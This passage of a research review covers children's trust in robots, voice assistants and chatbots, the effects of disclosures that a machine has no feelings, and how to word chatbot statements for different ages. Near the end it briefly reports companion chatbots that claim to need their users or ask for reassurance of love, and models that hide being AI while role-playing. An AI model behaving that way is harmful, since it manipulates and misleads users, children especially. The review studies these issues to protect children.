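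It is less clear whether younger children favour people or robots. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. According to Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans*, the younger ones were more willing to accept new information from a person who had been wrong than from a robot that had, while the older ones distrusted both. Stower, Kappas and Sommer tested 111 children aged three to six and found that they mostly endorsed whichever informant had been accurate, but leaned towards the robot when both the robot and the person had been.

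These results are compatible because the two experiments gave children different choices. Each child in Li and Yow's experiment saw only one informant, so a child who found robots more fun could not choose one over a person. Children in the other experiment could, and they also strongly preferred the robot when asked social questions about the two, so some may have picked its words because they liked it. Their parents guided them through the test at home, as PsyPost notes, which may have added some noise. The most likely explanation is that three-year-olds enjoy a robot but forgive its mistakes less readily than a person's.

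As children get older, their trust depends more on the topic. *Children's trust in and learning from voice assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared children aged four to five with children aged seven to eight. The older children were more inclined to trust a voice assistant about facts and a person about the experimenter, who was that person's friend. A second study found the same pattern when children chose whom to ask. In *Is the Device Always Right?*, presented at a conference, Girouard (2021) reported that the younger group trusted the assistant even for personal information about the researcher. A five-year-old may therefore believe a new toy that claims to know what Grandma likes, while an eight-year-old is more likely to ask how it could know.

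Other results also suggest that trust in machines about facts grows with age. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, found that children trusted voice assistants more than people. This preference was stronger in six-year-olds than in four- and five-year-olds, and stronger in adults than in children. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report that by age seven, children often prefer technology to teachers, other adults and other children as a source of science facts, current events and predictions about the future.

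Haber and colleagues found results that don't fit this trend. They asked 310 children aged four to six whether they would rather put science questions to a voice assistant or a person, then read out an explanation from each. Children preferred the assistant to another child and to a teacher. But six-year-olds leaned more towards the teacher than four-year-olds did, possibly because many four-year-olds hadn't started school and had little idea what a teacher knows. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because each child was asked about the assistant they knew best, while the teacher was a stranger shown in a picture.

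In the experiment, one informant always gave a real explanation, for example that a light comes on because electricity flows round a complete circuit. The other gave circular explanations, such as that the lights turn on because the switch is turned on and gives us light. When the teacher gave the circular explanations, children were divided about whether the teacher was good at explaining. The most worrying result is that when the assistant gave them, most children still said it was good at explaining. However, the experimenter asked whose explanation the child *liked*, which isn't quite the same as asking which one was true.

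### When the machine gets something wrong

Children can lose trust in a machine within a few minutes. In the word game, Nao or the woman gave four right answers and then four wrong ones. More than half of the children in every group still followed their partner after one wrong answer, but fewer than half did after two.

How the partner reacted to its mistake had some effect on children's trust. The partner either said "oops I made a mistake", added "I am so sorry", or pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one." Children lost trust fastest in the partner that taunted them. Six- and seven-year-olds were less forgiving than four- and five-year-olds of a robot that admitted a mistake without apologising, but they trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children know people often apologise out of politeness, and so take a machine's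 apology as more sincere. If so, that reasoning is wrong for chatbots, which can produce "I'm so sorry" as easily as any other sentence.

Regaining a child's trust is harder than gaining it. In *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), 94 Italian children aged three to nine played a game in which an experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes. A partner, either the robot Nao or a person, always guessed first. The partner guessed right until the child had copied its guess three times in a row, then wrong until the child had gone against it three times in a row, then right again. Children were slower to follow the partner in this last stage than in the first.

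Overall, whether the partner was a robot or a person made no difference, although the children thought the robot had less of a mind. A difference appeared only when the researchers adjusted for whether children understood that people can have false beliefs. Three-year-olds then trusted the person more, and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more. The evidence for the three-year-olds' preference is weak because the difference was small compared with its margin of error. The scoring is also noisy, because a child who picked boxes at random would have about an even chance of copying the partner three times in a row within the ten rounds allowed.

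Children who understood false beliefs were slower to trust either partner. This was reasonable, because the partner hadn't seen where the doll went and could only guess. Few children are likely to think of asking how a chatbot could know what it has just told them.

### A robot that thinks or a robot that feels

Older children seem to trust a chatbot that says "I understand" about different topics from one that says "I care about you". *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 287 children aged six to nine. An experimenter showed them pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour and told them what each could do. One could understand, remember and make choices. Another could feel happy, sad or loving and knew what was nice and what was mean. A third could get hungry, tired and sick. The first two studies also included a robot that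 could do none of these things.

In the second study, 96 children rated the robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| The robot can... | How smart is it? | How nice is it? | Would you like to learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| understand things | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| feel emotions | 1.51 | 2.45 | 1.62 |
| feel its body | 1.34 | 2.02 | 1.51 |
| do none of these | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.99 |

The third study tested whether these opinions affected whom children trusted. Half of its 96 children heard a thinking robot and a feeling robot give different names for a new object. From about seven and a half, children chose the thinking robot's name more often than chance. Younger children showed no clear preference. The other half imagined giving stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot's gift to copy. They favored neither robot at any age, even though they had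 heard that the feeling robot knew what was nice and what was mean.

An eight-year-old may find a chatbot nicer if it says it has feelings, but no more reliable about facts. A six-year-old may not separate niceness from reliability. The effect is probably weaker outside the laboratory, because the experimenter stressed the difference between the robots and called them "the Mind robot" and "the Heart robot" in every question. More importantly, an adult told the children about the robots' minds, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe a robot's description of itself.

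Other experiments have had mixed results on whether children's ideas about a machine's mind affect their trust. Brink and Wellman found that children trusted a robot more if they thought it had psychological abilities, such as thinking and knowing good from bad. Flanagan and colleagues found no such link, but children who thought the robot knew the answers to many questions did trust it more. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found no link between whom children chose to ask and what they thought each informant could know. The results may differ partly because the studies asked children different questions. "Can it think?" covers much more than "Does it know a lot?", and only the second is obviously relevant to whether a machine knows the name of an object.

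### Asking ChatGPT or a parent

Most of these machines were robots or smart speakers with scripted lines. In September 2026, Kim Astor and Gustaf Gredebäck of Uppsala University and the independent researchers Katja Kallin and Adam Ström published an experiment with a current chatbot. They let 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds choose between ChatGPT's voice on an iPad and their parent, who was on the phone in a nearby room. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the experiment in detail.

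Each child chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes, saw a short demonstration and then heard 21 questions. Seven were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were personal, such as what the child's first word had been. The other seven were about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. The child chose who should answer each question, and only that informant replied.

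The scores run from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to +7, for a child who always chose ChatGPT. With seven questions of each kind, this range fits a score that subtracts the number of times a child chose the parent from the number of times the child chose ChatGPT. If so, six-year-olds, who averaged 2.74 on questions about other people, chose ChatGPT on an average of about 4.9 of those seven questions, because (7 + 2.74) ÷ 2 ≈ 4.9.

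| Kind of question | Score, age 6 | Questions to ChatGPT (of 7) | Score, age 8 | Questions to ChatGPT (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 | 4.6 | 2.09 | 4.5 |
| Other people | 2.74 | 4.9 | 2.83 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | 2.2 | −4.26 | 1.4 |

Children chose ChatGPT for about 70% of the questions about other people. This was slightly more than for questions about facts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had made no prediction about these questions, because children might have seen humans as the experts on other people. The 70% is an average, so it doesn't show whether most children chose ChatGPT for only some of the questions or a few chose it for all of them.

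Six-year-olds directed about two of the seven personal questions to ChatGPT, although it had only their names and interests and no information about their first words, for example. Some may just have wanted to hear what it would say, but the result fits the earlier finding that younger children will trust a voice assistant about someone's personal life. By age eight, children left most of these questions to their parents. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

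The children chose ChatGPT even though about 70% of the six-year-olds and 94% of the eight-year-olds said it could make mistakes. When asked who knew the most, 51% of the children named the AI and 23% named their parent. Nearly all of those who named their parent were six. The older children both trusted the AI more and were more aware that it could be wrong. Astor and colleagues call this a paradox, but it needn't be one, since an encyclopaedia with some errors can still contain more information than a parent knows.

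This experiment is good evidence that many six- and eight-year-olds will ask a chatbot about someone else's intentions, but it didn't test whether they believe the answer. No child had to choose between conflicting answers from ChatGPT and a parent. ChatGPT also had the advantages of novelty and a practice session, and the families all lived near one Swedish university.

### "I think" and "I don't know"

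Adults often take "I think" as a warning that the speaker may be wrong. Nao and the woman in the word game both said "I think" before every suggestion, and most children followed the suggestions anyway. Neither partner ever left the phrase out, so the game can't show whether it made some children less likely to follow a suggestion.

Research on people suggests that young children readily trust a speaker who sounds confident. In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues review a 2011 experiment in which a confident speaker and a cautious speaker disagreed. Adults and five- and six-year-olds both trusted the confident speaker at first. After learning that this speaker had been wrong before, the adults switched to the cautious one, but the children didn't. A chatbot that always sounds sure could keep a young child's trust in the same way, though this is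 an inference from research on human speakers.

Children often trust a speaker less for admitting ignorance. They tend to treat a person who says "I don't know" much like one who gives a wrong answer, at least when the answer is available. The same seems to be true of machines. MIT Technology Review reports that voice assistants often said "I don't know" when children asked about the Easter bunny or the tooth fairy, which made the assistants seem less trustworthy.

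When no answer to a question is available, "I don't know" is the best reply. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues tested whether children recognise this. They showed 124 children aged 5 to 12 pairs of smart speakers answering the same question, and had them pick which speaker was better. When asked how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world, one speaker gave an exact number in the hundreds of trillions, while the other said it didn't know because nobody could answer that precisely.

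Younger children usually picked the exact number over "I do not know". From about age eight, most children preferred "I do not know" for questions about the future, such as what the most popular boys' name will be in three years. For impossible counts, they did not consistently prefer it until ten. With human experts, children had learned to accept ignorance in the opposite order, about numbers first and the future later. The researchers suggest that children expect a computer to be brilliant at counting but no better than a person at predicting. Children who were familiar with smart speakers were *more* likely to accept the impossible answers, especially if they were older.

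If a child asks a chatbot whether it has feelings, "I don't know, and nobody can be sure" may be a more accurate answer than yes or no. A ten-year-old can probably accept that as a good answer to a hard question, but a six-year-old may think the chatbot is bad at answering and prefer a toy that says "Yes, I do!" No experiment described here tested this. A single admission of ignorance needn't make children distrust a chatbot, though, because preschoolers continue to trust a person who admits ignorance about some things but is confident about others.

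### Going along with a machine

Children may also do or say what a machine suggests without believing it. In 2018, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues had people make simple visual judgements after hearing a group of small humanoid robots give their answers. Children aged seven to nine went along with the robots even when the robots were wrong, while adults resisted. The children could see the right answer, so at least some of them were probably giving in to the group rather than trusting it. That year, Randi Williams and colleagues reported that a talking doll could influence children's judgements about bad behaviour.

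Following a partner in a word game is more sensible, because the child has no better way to find the answer. Children also stopped following the partner when it no longer helped, and they stopped soonest when it said it had tricked them. This suggests that a single machine has limited influence over children who get immediate feedback. A chatbot at home usually speaks alone, which should put less pressure on a child than a group would, but the child gets no such feedback when the chatbot gives bad advice.

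### Trust in its facts, its good will and its claims about itself

In Pesch and Koenig's experiments, preschoolers still learned from people who broke commitments. Children can similarly trust a machine about facts without trusting that it means well, so they may listen to an accurate chatbot as a teacher but trust it less as a friend.

Limited evidence suggests that children seldom suspect machines of bad intentions. In Stower and colleagues' experiment, children thought that a person who had been wrong did things on purpose, but did not think this of a robot that had made the same kind of error. Children aged four to seven did recognise bad intentions when a partner announced them with "ha ha". A chatbot that puts its company's interests ahead of the child's is unlikely to give such an obvious sign.

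Children are also slow to worry about people who might misuse a device. Girouard and Gelman taught children aged 4 to 17 how location trackers work and asked whether it was acceptable to track someone else's belongings. Before about 11, children focused almost entirely on how useful this would be for finding lost things. They were just as untroubled by a stranger looking at someone's online photos, and some blamed the owner for posting them. Their answers suggest that few eight-year-olds will ask who else benefits when a chatbot says "You can tell me anything," although these children weren't judging the intentions of the device itself.

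Researchers have done the least work on whether children believe what a machine says about itself. None of these experiments tested whether children believed a machine's claims about its own feelings or intentions. Accuracy trials, the usual method, would be hard to adapt because they rely on the child comparing an informant's words with the world, and a child can't check a claim like "I get lonely" that way.

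We might expect young children to believe such claims because they start out trusting, can't catch the machine in an error, and tend to assume that a knowledgeable informant is also good. The Uppsala child's remark about "my mom" suggests another reason. If a mother is the best source on her own child, a chatbot could seem the best source on itself. Older children have more reason to doubt the claim, since most already doubt that machines feel, and a disclosure may strengthen that doubt. They also know that being right about the moon doesn't make someone an expert on everything.

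An experiment could test whether children are more likely to believe what a chatbot says about itself when it has been right about other things. One chatbot would be right about familiar facts and another wrong, and then both would say that they have feelings. If six-year-olds believed only the accurate one, that would suggest that correct answers about penguins, for example, also make a chatbot more convincing when it says "I would never hurt you."

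## What happens when children are told that the machine has no mind

A disclosure is a statement telling the user that the speaker is a machine or lacks certain human capacities, such as "I'm an AI and I don't have feelings." Many proposals for protecting children rely on disclosures, on the assumption that a child who knows what a chatbot lacks will doubt its claims to care and grow less attached to it. In experiments with robots, disclosures have greatly changed what children aged about eight to ten say a robot is, but have had smaller and less consistent effects on trust and closeness.

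### Explaining how a robot works

Early studies gave little reason to expect any effect. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* describes how Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues introduced 60 children aged 8 to 13 to two humanoid robots at MIT in 2001. Cog's chief developer explained its mechanics to the children who met it, then let each of them switch off its automatic behaviour and control it. The children still treated Cog as if it were alive, and most had no interest in how it worked. The researchers didn't compare them with children who heard no explanation, so they may have missed a small effect.

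In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent or as a Machine*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016) introduced 22 children aged three to seven to Tega, a fluffy robot that a researcher secretly controlled. Some children heard Tega called "your new friend", and others "the robot" and "it". The two groups gave similar answers about Tega afterwards. Across both groups, every child said it could be happy, 74% said it could think and 70% said it could be sad.

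The introduction may have affected how relaxed the children were. About 55% of parents in the "friend" group remarked that their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual, compared with none in the "machine" group. With around 11 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on their beliefs. It also tested a very weak disclosure, since calling Tega "it" isn't the same as telling a child that Tega can't be sad.

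*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) argued that such studies had disclosed the wrong thing. Children can believe that a robot has a mind and also that people built and control it, so explaining its motors and programs does not change their belief that it has feelings. If this argument is right, a disclosure has to tell children that the robot lacks human psychological abilities.

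### Fourteen disclosures in twelve minutes

Van Straten and colleagues had 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine each spend about 12 minutes with the robot Nao. The robot made small talk, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An adult sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times, telling half the children what Nao lacked and making unrelated remarks of about the same length to the other half.

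| What Nao had just done | What one group heard | What the other group heard |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about the child's favourite colour | "Robots are machines, and machines don't like or dislike anything." | There are more colours than anyone could think of |
| Said that people are happy when they win | "Nao doesn't feel anything!" | Soccer matches are often on television |
| Told a story | Someone put the story into Nao's computer beforehand | Fairy tales often have dragons, wizards and witches |

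The adult also showed some of the robot's limits. She turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it kept talking as though nothing had happened. She had the child answer one of its questions with "pizza", which it couldn't handle because its computer contained only replies about fries and pancakes.

A second researcher then asked each child to rate how much various statements applied, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The last column shows how much of the variation in the children's ratings was associated with hearing the disclosures.

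| What the child rated | Unrelated remarks | Disclosures | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
| Nao is a kind of person and not a fake or a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| I can trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| It felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
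| Nao is a friend | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (not reliable) |

The effect on children's beliefs about whether Nao could think and feel is very large by the standards of psychology, but some of it may come from children repeating what they had heard. An adult had just told them that Nao couldn't think for itself, choose or be happy, and they then answered questions about whether it could do these things. Van Straten and colleagues foresaw this problem and, as a check, included the questions about whether Nao was a kind of person. That check is only partly independent, because the adult had also called Nao a machine several times.

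Answers to another question suggest that the children were less convinced than the first row of the table implies. They placed Nao on a scale from 1 (a human) to 9 (a machine). Children who had not heard the disclosures averaged 5.03. Those who had heard the 14 disclosures averaged 6.00, which is still closer to the middle of the scale than to the machine end.

The results fit the idea that earlier studies had disclosed the wrong thing, but they don't prove it. Many of the 14 disclosures also covered plastic, wires and programming, and no group heard only about those. Van Straten and colleagues also made disclosures far more often than earlier studies did, and used a five-point scale, which can detect changes that the yes-or-no questions in the Tega study would miss.

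The fall in trust is ambiguous too. The trust questions covered honesty and whether Nao could keep a secret. Children may have concluded that a machine can't be honest or mean well, or felt that Nao had been hiding something the adult then revealed. Trust remained high, at 3.89 out of 5, so children would probably still tell the robot things.

The disclosures had no reliable effect on closeness. Van Straten and colleagues explain this by noting that children of this age also feel close to pets, television characters and imaginary friends. But the experiment can't rule out a modest effect, because the answers varied so much that the true change could plausibly be anything from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of 0.4, about as large as the fall in trust.

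Several of the 14 disclosures would not work for a chatbot built on a large language model. It has no trouble with "pizza", and a child told that it can only repeat stored sentences will soon find out this is wrong. "It can't think" is harder to defend for a program that can help with homework. "It doesn't feel anything" is easier to defend, but the child would have to accept it without a demonstration like turning Nao round. A disclosure about a chatbot may therefore change children's beliefs less than these did, though nobody has repeated the experiment with one.

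### When the robot explains itself

Van Straten and colleagues had an adult speak partly because children find adults more credible, and partly because a robot that explains its own lack of self-awareness sounds self-aware. The adult's script still had a similar problem. When Nao pointed in the wrong direction, the adult told the child that it had "wanted" to point at them.

In the experiment, an assistant in the room secretly controlled Nao while the adult told children that the computer inside it determined everything. Van Straten and colleagues examined the effect of this secrecy in *The wizard and I* (2022). For that study, 168 children aged seven to ten each met Nao once. Some could see that a person was controlling it and others couldn't. Nao also described itself to some children in each group.

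Children who knew about the operator thought Nao was less autonomous and less humanlike. Those who heard it describe itself thought it was less similar to them, although the researchers had suspected that self-description might encourage children to see a robot as a social being. Neither change affected whether children thought Nao was alive, whether they felt as if a person was there, how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it. Each comparison had about 84 children per group, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

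*Anthropomorphism of Robots* reports that participants found a robot more humanlike when they were told that a person was controlling it. They may have been describing the person rather than the robot. Most chatbots have no operator choosing each reply, so the nearest equivalent would be telling a child that people at a company trained the chatbot and wrote its instructions. The child could take this to mean that the chatbot has no intentions of its own, or that a friendly person is speaking through it.

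*Transparent robots* (2023) tested a disclosure made by the robot itself. In the study, 276 children aged eight to ten interacted with a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or didn't mention this. Children who heard the disclosure trusted the robot less and felt less close to it.

The effect on trust was statistically linked to how humanlike the children thought the robot was. The effect on closeness was linked both to this and to how similar to themselves they thought it was. A child who hears that the robot has no feelings may see it as less of a person and then feel less close to it. But the researchers randomly assigned the disclosure, not the beliefs, so they can't be sure that the changes happened in this order.

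The 2020 and 2023 results on closeness may not conflict. The later experiment had nearly twice as many children, so it was better able to detect a small fall. Children may also be more affected when a machine they have just befriended says "I have no feelings" than when an adult says this about it. No experiment has compared the two speakers directly. The comparison matters for toys because a company can program a toy to say it has no feelings but can't ensure that a parent will say so.

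It isn't necessarily better for children to feel less close to a robot. In a University of Amsterdam summary of her doctoral thesis, van Straten says that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the technology. She concludes that robots might be able to provide the benefits of friendship, for example to a child alone in hospital, without deceiving anyone. The 2023 results, which came after the thesis, suggest that honesty may weaken the friendship somewhat, but they don't show that it prevents one.

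### A warm chatbot and a transparent one

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, to compare chatbots that did and didn't disclose that they had no mind. Participants didn't talk to a chatbot themselves, but read two short transcripts that the researchers had generated with GPT-4.5. In both, a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas in a group project.

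In the "relational" transcript, the chatbot said "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you" and later "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the "transparent" transcript, it said, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting." It then gave impersonal advice, mentioning what research shows and what many students feel. In both transcripts, the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the group.

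After each transcript, the adolescents rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |

All of these differences were statistically reliable except the one in helpfulness. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. If so, designers could have a chatbot disclose its limits with no downside. But the figures don't support this conclusion very well, and it is safer to assume that adolescents found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful, though still helpful. The gap in helpfulness was 0.41 points, larger than the gap in trust, and with this many raters it would have been reliable in a simple comparison of the averages. It was unreliable only in an analysis that adjusted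 for characteristics such as age.

The researchers then asked adolescents which chatbot they would rather use, and parents which one they would rather their child used. These percentages leave out people who were unsure, as well as those who wanted neither chatbot, including 27 adolescents.

| Preference | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
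| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Parents were twice as likely as adolescents to prefer the transparent chatbot, but more than half still chose the one that said "I care". If a company let parents choose the style, most children would therefore not get a transparent chatbot.

Compared with adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot, those who preferred the relational one reported more stress and anxiety, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. They also had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both chatbots equally. Depression didn't differ reliably between the groups. Kim and colleagues worry that the adolescents most attracted to a warm chatbot are also the most likely to become dependent on it.

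This concern is reasonable, but most of the adolescents who chose the relational chatbot were probably not in distress. Their anxiety scores averaged 51.3 on a scale where the average young person scores 50 and most score between 40 and 60. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, and they were less anxious than average, with a mean score of 44.9. The study measured anxiety and preference at the same time, so it can't show whether using relational chatbots helps or harms anxious adolescents.

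The study also can't show how much of the difference came from the disclosure. The transparent chatbot mentioned its lack of feelings once, but it also avoided "I", gave only mild praise and promised nothing. The student's lines differed too, with a day that "was awful" in one transcript and "wasn't good" in the other. Kim and colleagues didn't test a friendly chatbot that says it has no feelings. They also asked adolescents to judge how emotionally close a chatbot was from someone else's supposed conversation with it. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a month might answer very differently.

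Other suggestions for making chatbots seem less human have even less evidence. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists a proposal by Abercrombie and colleagues to replace "I" with "Language models", and notes that Abercrombie's team did not measure how people perceived the result or how it affected them. Freire and colleagues suggest regularly inviting users to adjust a chatbot's personality, as players do with a video game character, to remind them that someone constructed it. Children might understand this better than a sentence about feelings, since they already know how to direct a doll, but this also needs testing.

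### The dispute over reminders

Some disclosures appear once, at the start, while others are repeated. New York, for example, requires companion platforms to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may fail and could do harm. Their paper is an opinion piece and reports no new experiment.

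Researchers quoted in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* think reminders may fail because people attached to chatbots already know they are talking to one. Laestadius says the evidence "does not currently support" the idea that remembering this would prevent attachment.

They also describe two ways in which reminders could do harm, one of which is by encouraging people to confide. Campos-Castillo explains in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that many people tell chatbots private things because they believe a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn others at school against them. Confiding in someone tends to strengthen attachment, so reminding people that the listener is a machine might strengthen the attachment that the reminder is supposed to weaken.

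Reminders that a chatbot isn't human can also cause distress. People who get comfort from a chatbot may also feel sad that it isn't human, and hearing it again may make a lonely person feel lonelier. In extreme cases, the two researchers warn, a reminder that the companion doesn't exist in this reality might contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join it. They base this last warning on individual cases, including a young person's final message. Such cases are a reason for caution but can't show what effect a reminder would have.

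These arguments are in some tension. If reminders don't work because users already know that a chatbot isn't human, it is less obvious why a reminder would make them confide more or feel worse. One possible answer is that someone absorbed in a conversation may stop thinking about this fact, and a reminder would bring it back along with any feelings about it. But a reminder might then also help the person to stop and think, as lawmakers hope. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the conversation is about. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves suggest that reminders may do less harm when the conversation isn't emotional, and they want research on when to send them and when to pause them.

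Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument that users already know what a reminder would tell them applies better to teenagers than to young children. About three in four British teenagers say that AI companions can't feel, but perhaps two in three preschoolers think that a chatbot does have feelings. Telling these preschoolers "I don't have feelings" would give them new information, while most of them already believe "I'm not a human". The van Straten experiments also show that disclosure can reduce trust, and in one case closeness, among children of eight to ten. However, these children had only just met the robot, whereas Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about lonely users in long relationships.

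Few researchers have replied directly to Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. Gökçe Şahin, who writes about child-centred language models, recommends reminding children "on a reasonable basis" that they are talking to a tool, and cites the pair as a contrary view without trying to rebut it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes requiring companies to tell people, before they start using a chatbot, that regular use may make them less inclined to turn to other people for support. This would be new to many teenagers, but a young child would find it hard to imagine such a gradual change.

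An experiment with another kind of disclosure suggests that telling people something new may matter more than repeating what they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a label saying that they were talking to an AI before discussing a policy with a chatbot. Others saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and a third group saw neither. Disclosing the intention made the chatbot less persuasive. The AI label added little information, since 98% of those who saw no label also knew that they had been talking to a chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

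This study suggests a useful experiment with children, although it did not examine children or attachment. Most children know that a chatbot is a machine, but few seem to think about what its company wants. A chatbot that says "The company that made me wants you to keep talking" might therefore change more minds than one that says "I'm an AI", though it could also confuse a six-year-old.

None of these studies compared different frequencies of reminder. The adult in van Straten and colleagues' 2020 experiment gave more than one disclosure a minute, while New York's law requires one every three hours, and there is no evidence on which frequency works best. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to four weeks of chatbot conversations that differed in voice and topic, and measured loneliness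 and emotional dependence. A similar trial could vary how often reminders appear, with extra safeguards if the participants were teenagers.

### Younger children, longer use and mixed messages

Nobody has properly tested the effect of telling children under seven that a machine has no mind, although they are the most likely to believe that a machine feels. The Tega study included younger children, but nobody told them that the robot lacked feelings. Van Straten and colleagues chose eight- and nine-year-olds for their 2020 experiment partly because children of that age are getting better at telling what is real in the media. A four-year-old might accept an adult's statement that a toy has no feelings and repeat it when asked, but still comfort the toy when it says it is sad, so a questionnaire alone would make the disclosure look successful.

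It is also unclear how long the effects last. In the 2020 experiment, children answered the questions immediately after the last disclosure. A child with a talking toy at home might hear one disclosure on the first day and thousands of friendly sentences over the following weeks.

Those sentences may contradict the disclosure, another situation these experiments didn't cover. In the 2020 experiment, Nao never claimed to have human abilities, so it didn't contradict what the adult disclosed. Companion chatbots say many things that would. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed their users, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. To accept a banner saying that such a character has no feelings, the user has to believe the company over the character. The 2023 experiment suggests that children take some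 notice of what a robot says about itself. If so, they may also take notice when a character says that it has feelings.

The character a chatbot plays can also keep it from disclosing that it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested how often language models said they were AI when asked. Longer instructions about how to behave, of about 200 words, generally made them say so less often. The effect was greatest for role-play, even though the instructions didn't mention how to answer questions about identity. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" helped in some cases. With Hume's models, it consistently improved disclosure when the question was typed but made almost no difference when it was spoken, which is how a young child would ask a toy.

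## Writing a chatbot's statements for different ages and testing them

A disclosure is only one of the things a children's chatbot says about itself. Someone also has to write its wants, promises, refusals and goodbyes. None of the experiments described so far compared wordings age by age, so a writer has to draft from more general evidence about what children understand and then check the draft with children. The work goes in this order:

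1. Pick one sentence that the chatbot really says, such as "I want to help you", and note when it says it.
2. Write down the misreading to avoid, in a child's words: "It likes me, so it won't tell me anything wrong."
3. Draft a replacement for one age group, changing as little else as possible.
4. Try the old and new versions on children of that age who have heard neither.
5. Revise, and look for new misreadings as well as the old one. A child who no longer thinks that the chatbot likes them may now think that it dislikes them.

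A writer can script the exact sentences a simple toy says. A language model composes its own, so the writer gives it instructions with examples and has to check what the chatbot says after an hour of conversation as well as in the first minute.

Changing only one thing between two versions of a chatbot's reply is difficult. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a two-day workshop at which company staff, child-safety groups and researchers wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous. They meant to vary the warmth and keep the advice the same. In the warmer reply, the chatbot claimed, "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age," and the participants judged this version riskier. But the advice also differed, because the cooler reply suggested talking to a trusted adult, while the warmer one asked the teenager to report back to the chatbot.

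### What published guidance offers

Most guidance gives little detail on how to word particular sentences. In *Introducing "Developmentally Aligned Design"*, Kurian (2025) argues that designers should adapt AI to a child's level of development and respect the child's sensory and emotional boundaries. She had earlier warned of an "empathy gap" in large language models, which can sound caring without understanding what a child feels. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, updated in 2025, sets out ten requirements, including safety, transparency and support for children's development. The new edition also covers AI companions.

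UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* recommends adapting a chatbot's tone and authority to the child's stage, making clear when a child is talking to an AI, and not giving young users information with "unqualified confidence". Sounding less confident may reduce children's trust in a chatbot, since five- and six-year-olds tend to keep trusting a confident speaker. In a 2007 experiment by Jaswal and Malone, even three-year-olds became more sceptical of what a person told them when the person added "I think".

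The biggest gap in existing recommendations is age. The Digital Wellness Lab's *New Research* reports that most of them address children broadly, often treating everyone from birth to 17 as one group. A writer who follows them could easily write the same chatbot statement for a toddler and a sixth-former.

Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop was more specific, though it considered only teenagers. Participants agreed that a chatbot for under-18s should not imply that it is sentient or use language that discourages leaving. "I'll be sad if you go" does both. They did not settle when a chatbot may say "I want to help" without implying agency or a personal commitment. These are expert opinions, not based on teenagers' reactions to either sentence. Guidance for children's chatbots already relied on experts before ChatGPT. *Guidelines to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children* (Escobar-Planas,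 Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos, 2022) adapted general AI ethics principles using a Delphi study, in which specialists usually answer in rounds and revise their views after seeing other answers.

### Choosing the words

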